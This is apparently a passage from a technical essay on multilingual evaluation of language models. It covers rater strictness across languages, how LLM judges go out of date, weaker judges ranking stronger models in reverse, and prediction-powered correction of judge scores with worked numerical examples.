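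Choosing the better of two models for Finnish users requires only that the same raters, or equally strict ones, judge both in Finnish. Scores must also be comparable across languages if they are to show which languages a model serves badly. Kocmi and colleagues compare scores across languages when they call Japanese the most challenging language for summaries, so stricter Japanese raters could explain part of the result.

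Bilingual raters could help by scoring answers in both languages. Researchers could also have each group rate some answers written by skilled native speakers, without telling the raters who wrote them. If the Finnish raters gave these answers an average of 5.5 and the Hindi raters gave 6.5, the one-point gap between A's scores would probably come from the raters. This assumes the Finnish and Hindi writers were equally good, which is hard to check.

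Testing a metric doesn't require scores that are comparable across languages if researchers compare answers only within a language and then average the results. If they instead pool all the scores, a useless metric that gave every Hindi answer 0.9 and every Finnish answer 0.7 would correlate with the human scores in the example, just as the source-only sentinel did in translation by detecting difficult texts.

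Averaging models' scores across languages is safer. If the same raters score every model in each language, strict raters lower all the models' averages equally. But an average can hide differences between languages, even in tests with answer keys. Kreutzer and colleagues looked at the five best pretrained models on a European leaderboard for mathematics and general knowledge. Mixtral 8x7B came second on average across all languages but fourth in languages with fewer than 10 million speakers, such as Danish and Estonian.

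LLM judges can also be stricter in one language than in another. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, which would hide the gap that a multilingual evaluation is meant to measure. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* concludes that developers must validate both the judge and the prompting strategy in each language before using them. It adds that its results are no reason to leave out low-resource languages.

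### Does a validated metric stay valid?

Translation metrics that worked for statistical systems failed on neural ones, which is evidence against this premise. A metric reflects the mistakes that were common when its developers built it, and newer models make different ones.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three language models, using three methods for each, to judge pairs of answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The training answers came from weaker, mostly older models. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from stronger, mostly newer models.

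Outdated training explains at least part of the loss, because judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than the original judges. Any remaining loss might be because those answers were harder to judge. On the weaker models' answers, the retrained judges were nearly as good as the original ones, ranging from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. The models' strength matters more here than their age. For example, Qwen2.5 7B, in the stronger group, came out a month before Ministral 8B, in the weaker one.

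Nearly all the judges also did worse, by up to 10 points, on questions they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. Developers who train a judge on public ratings therefore need new questions to test it. The study covers trained judges and problems with a known solution, so it doesn't show how quickly a prompted judge of chat answers becomes outdated.

A judge can even rank models in reverse order if they are better than it is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for yes/no questions when the models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. An older model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and a newer one gets them right plus 10 more. Scored against the judge's answers, the older model gets 95, because it matches the judge's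 80 correct answers and 15 of its mistakes. The newer model gets only 90, because it loses a point for each of the 10 questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

So the fourth premise is false, but WMT's method doesn't rely on it, because WMT collects new human judgments every year. The method does need someone to pay for those judgments repeatedly. *EuroExec* acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the full study, because the original experts are no longer available. Adding even one new model may therefore require paying for new ratings of the old ones.

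### Rating fewer items

Having people rate only the most informative items can save money. WMT does this for translations, and for the multilingual summaries it used BLEU to find sets of reviews that models had summarised in different words. But two summaries can share few words and be equally good, so the selected summaries may not differ in quality.

Researchers can also choose which models to compare as the votes come in. Sargent and colleagues simulated this with ten models and 10,000 votes per trial. When they chose pairs at random, the votes established which model was best in 38% of trials. This rose to 52% when they used most of the votes on pairs that included a model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best. Adding an LLM judge's predictions for other prompts, with a statistical correction, raised it to 74%. The votes came from a reward model, a program that scores answers, so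 the gains with real people could be smaller.

### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

The correction is a form of prediction-powered inference. A judge scores many answers, people rate a small random sample, and researchers use the sample to estimate how far the judge's scores are off. If the judge alone scores N answers, and both people and the judge score another n, the estimate of a model's average human score is

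estimate = (average judge score on the N answers) + (average of human score − judge score on the n answers)

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 of a model's Swahili answers an average of 6.1 out of 7, and native speakers rate five others.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Judge | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
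| Difference | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |

The judge scores 0.8 points too high, so the estimate is 6.1 − 0.8 = 5.3. This is slightly above the human average of 5.2 because the judge's scores suggest that the five answers were a little worse than usual.

The method reduces the number of human ratings needed when the differences vary less than the human scores do. Here the variance is 0.7 for the human scores and 0.2 for the differences, so five ratings with the correction are about as precise as 17 without it. Real judges help much less, and five ratings are far too few to measure these variances reliably.

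With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the human scores, and the correction makes the estimate worse. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, describe a version that prevents this by multiplying every judge score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × (average judge score on the N answers) + (average of human score − λ × judge score on the n answers)

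At λ = 1 this is the original formula, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human ratings. Researchers choose the λ that gives the most precise estimate, which is 1 in the Swahili example. With enough data, this estimate is at least as precise as one from the human ratings alone.

### How much the correction can save

However many answers the judge scores, it can multiply the value of the human ratings by at most

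1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that when people and judges give yes/no verdicts, no other unbiased method that treats the scores the same way can do better.

The next table applies this limit to choices between two answers, assuming no ties, a model that wins half its comparisons, and a judge that makes mistakes equally often in both directions. Under these assumptions, ρ is twice the share of matching choices minus 1.

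| How often the judge matches people | ρ | Most that 100 human judgments can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 104 |
| 72% | 0.44 | 124 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 133 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 196 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 526 |

The three recent judges tested on MENLO agreed with native speakers on 72% to 75% of pairs without ties. Under these assumptions, they could replace at most a fifth to a quarter of the human judgments. When the judges graded single answers, the rank correlation between their grades and human grades was only about 0.3. If the Pearson correlation is similar, combining 100 human ratings with a judge's scores would give an estimate about as precise as 110 human ratings alone.

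Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can at most double the value of the ratings when it is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at the task. This is usually the case when a new model outperforms its judge. The condition is harder to apply to chat, where a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins, because an average model wins half of them and most judges agree with people more often than that. The limit of 1 / (1 − ρ²) still applies. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers in which GPT-4's choices matched experts' about 85% of the time, Dorner and colleagues found that the value of the ratings nearly doubled for some models but never fully did.

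Savings in practice have been modest. Dorner and colleagues report that a similar correction improved efficiency by only about 10% with the metrics of 2018. In later work on model evaluation, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. Boyeau and colleagues gained about 50% in a test on image classifiers, using each classifier's confidence in its own answers instead of a judge. In the simulation by Sargent and colleagues, the judge reduced the squared error of the models' ratings by 36%, equivalent to having 56% more votes.

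### What the correction requires

Researchers need separate human ratings for every model and language whose scores they want to correct, because a judge may score one model too high and another too low. An average correction would leave those biases in place. The method also assumes the human ratings are correct, so if raters prefer confident mistakes, the corrected scores will reflect that preference.

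The correction is also hard to combine with rating only informative items, because the judge's errors on those items may differ from its errors on the rest. Sargent and colleagues solve this by weighting each comparison by 1 divided by its probability of selection. A pair of models with a 1% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one with a 10% chance.

In their simulation, they calculated intervals that should have contained the true difference between two models 90% of the time. When the simulation favoured highly rated models, much as Arena did in 2025, the intervals for the worst-affected pair contained the true difference only 17% of the time with the unweighted correction and 88% with the weighted one. But weighting works only if every item has some chance of selection. WMT's annotators never see the inputs on which systems differ least, so no weights could recover how people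 would have rated those translations. Choosing inputs at random, with a higher chance for the informative ones, would solve this but be somewhat less efficient.

A better judge also lets researchers run expensive models less often. In a second simulation, Sargent and colleagues cut the cost of running the models by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with one halfway between perfect and poor, and almost nothing with a useless one. They also prove that when people's preferences are partly unpredictable, researchers can't estimate a pair of models' win rate with the usual precision if the share of human comparisons for that pair shrinks to zero. This holds even with an excellent judge.
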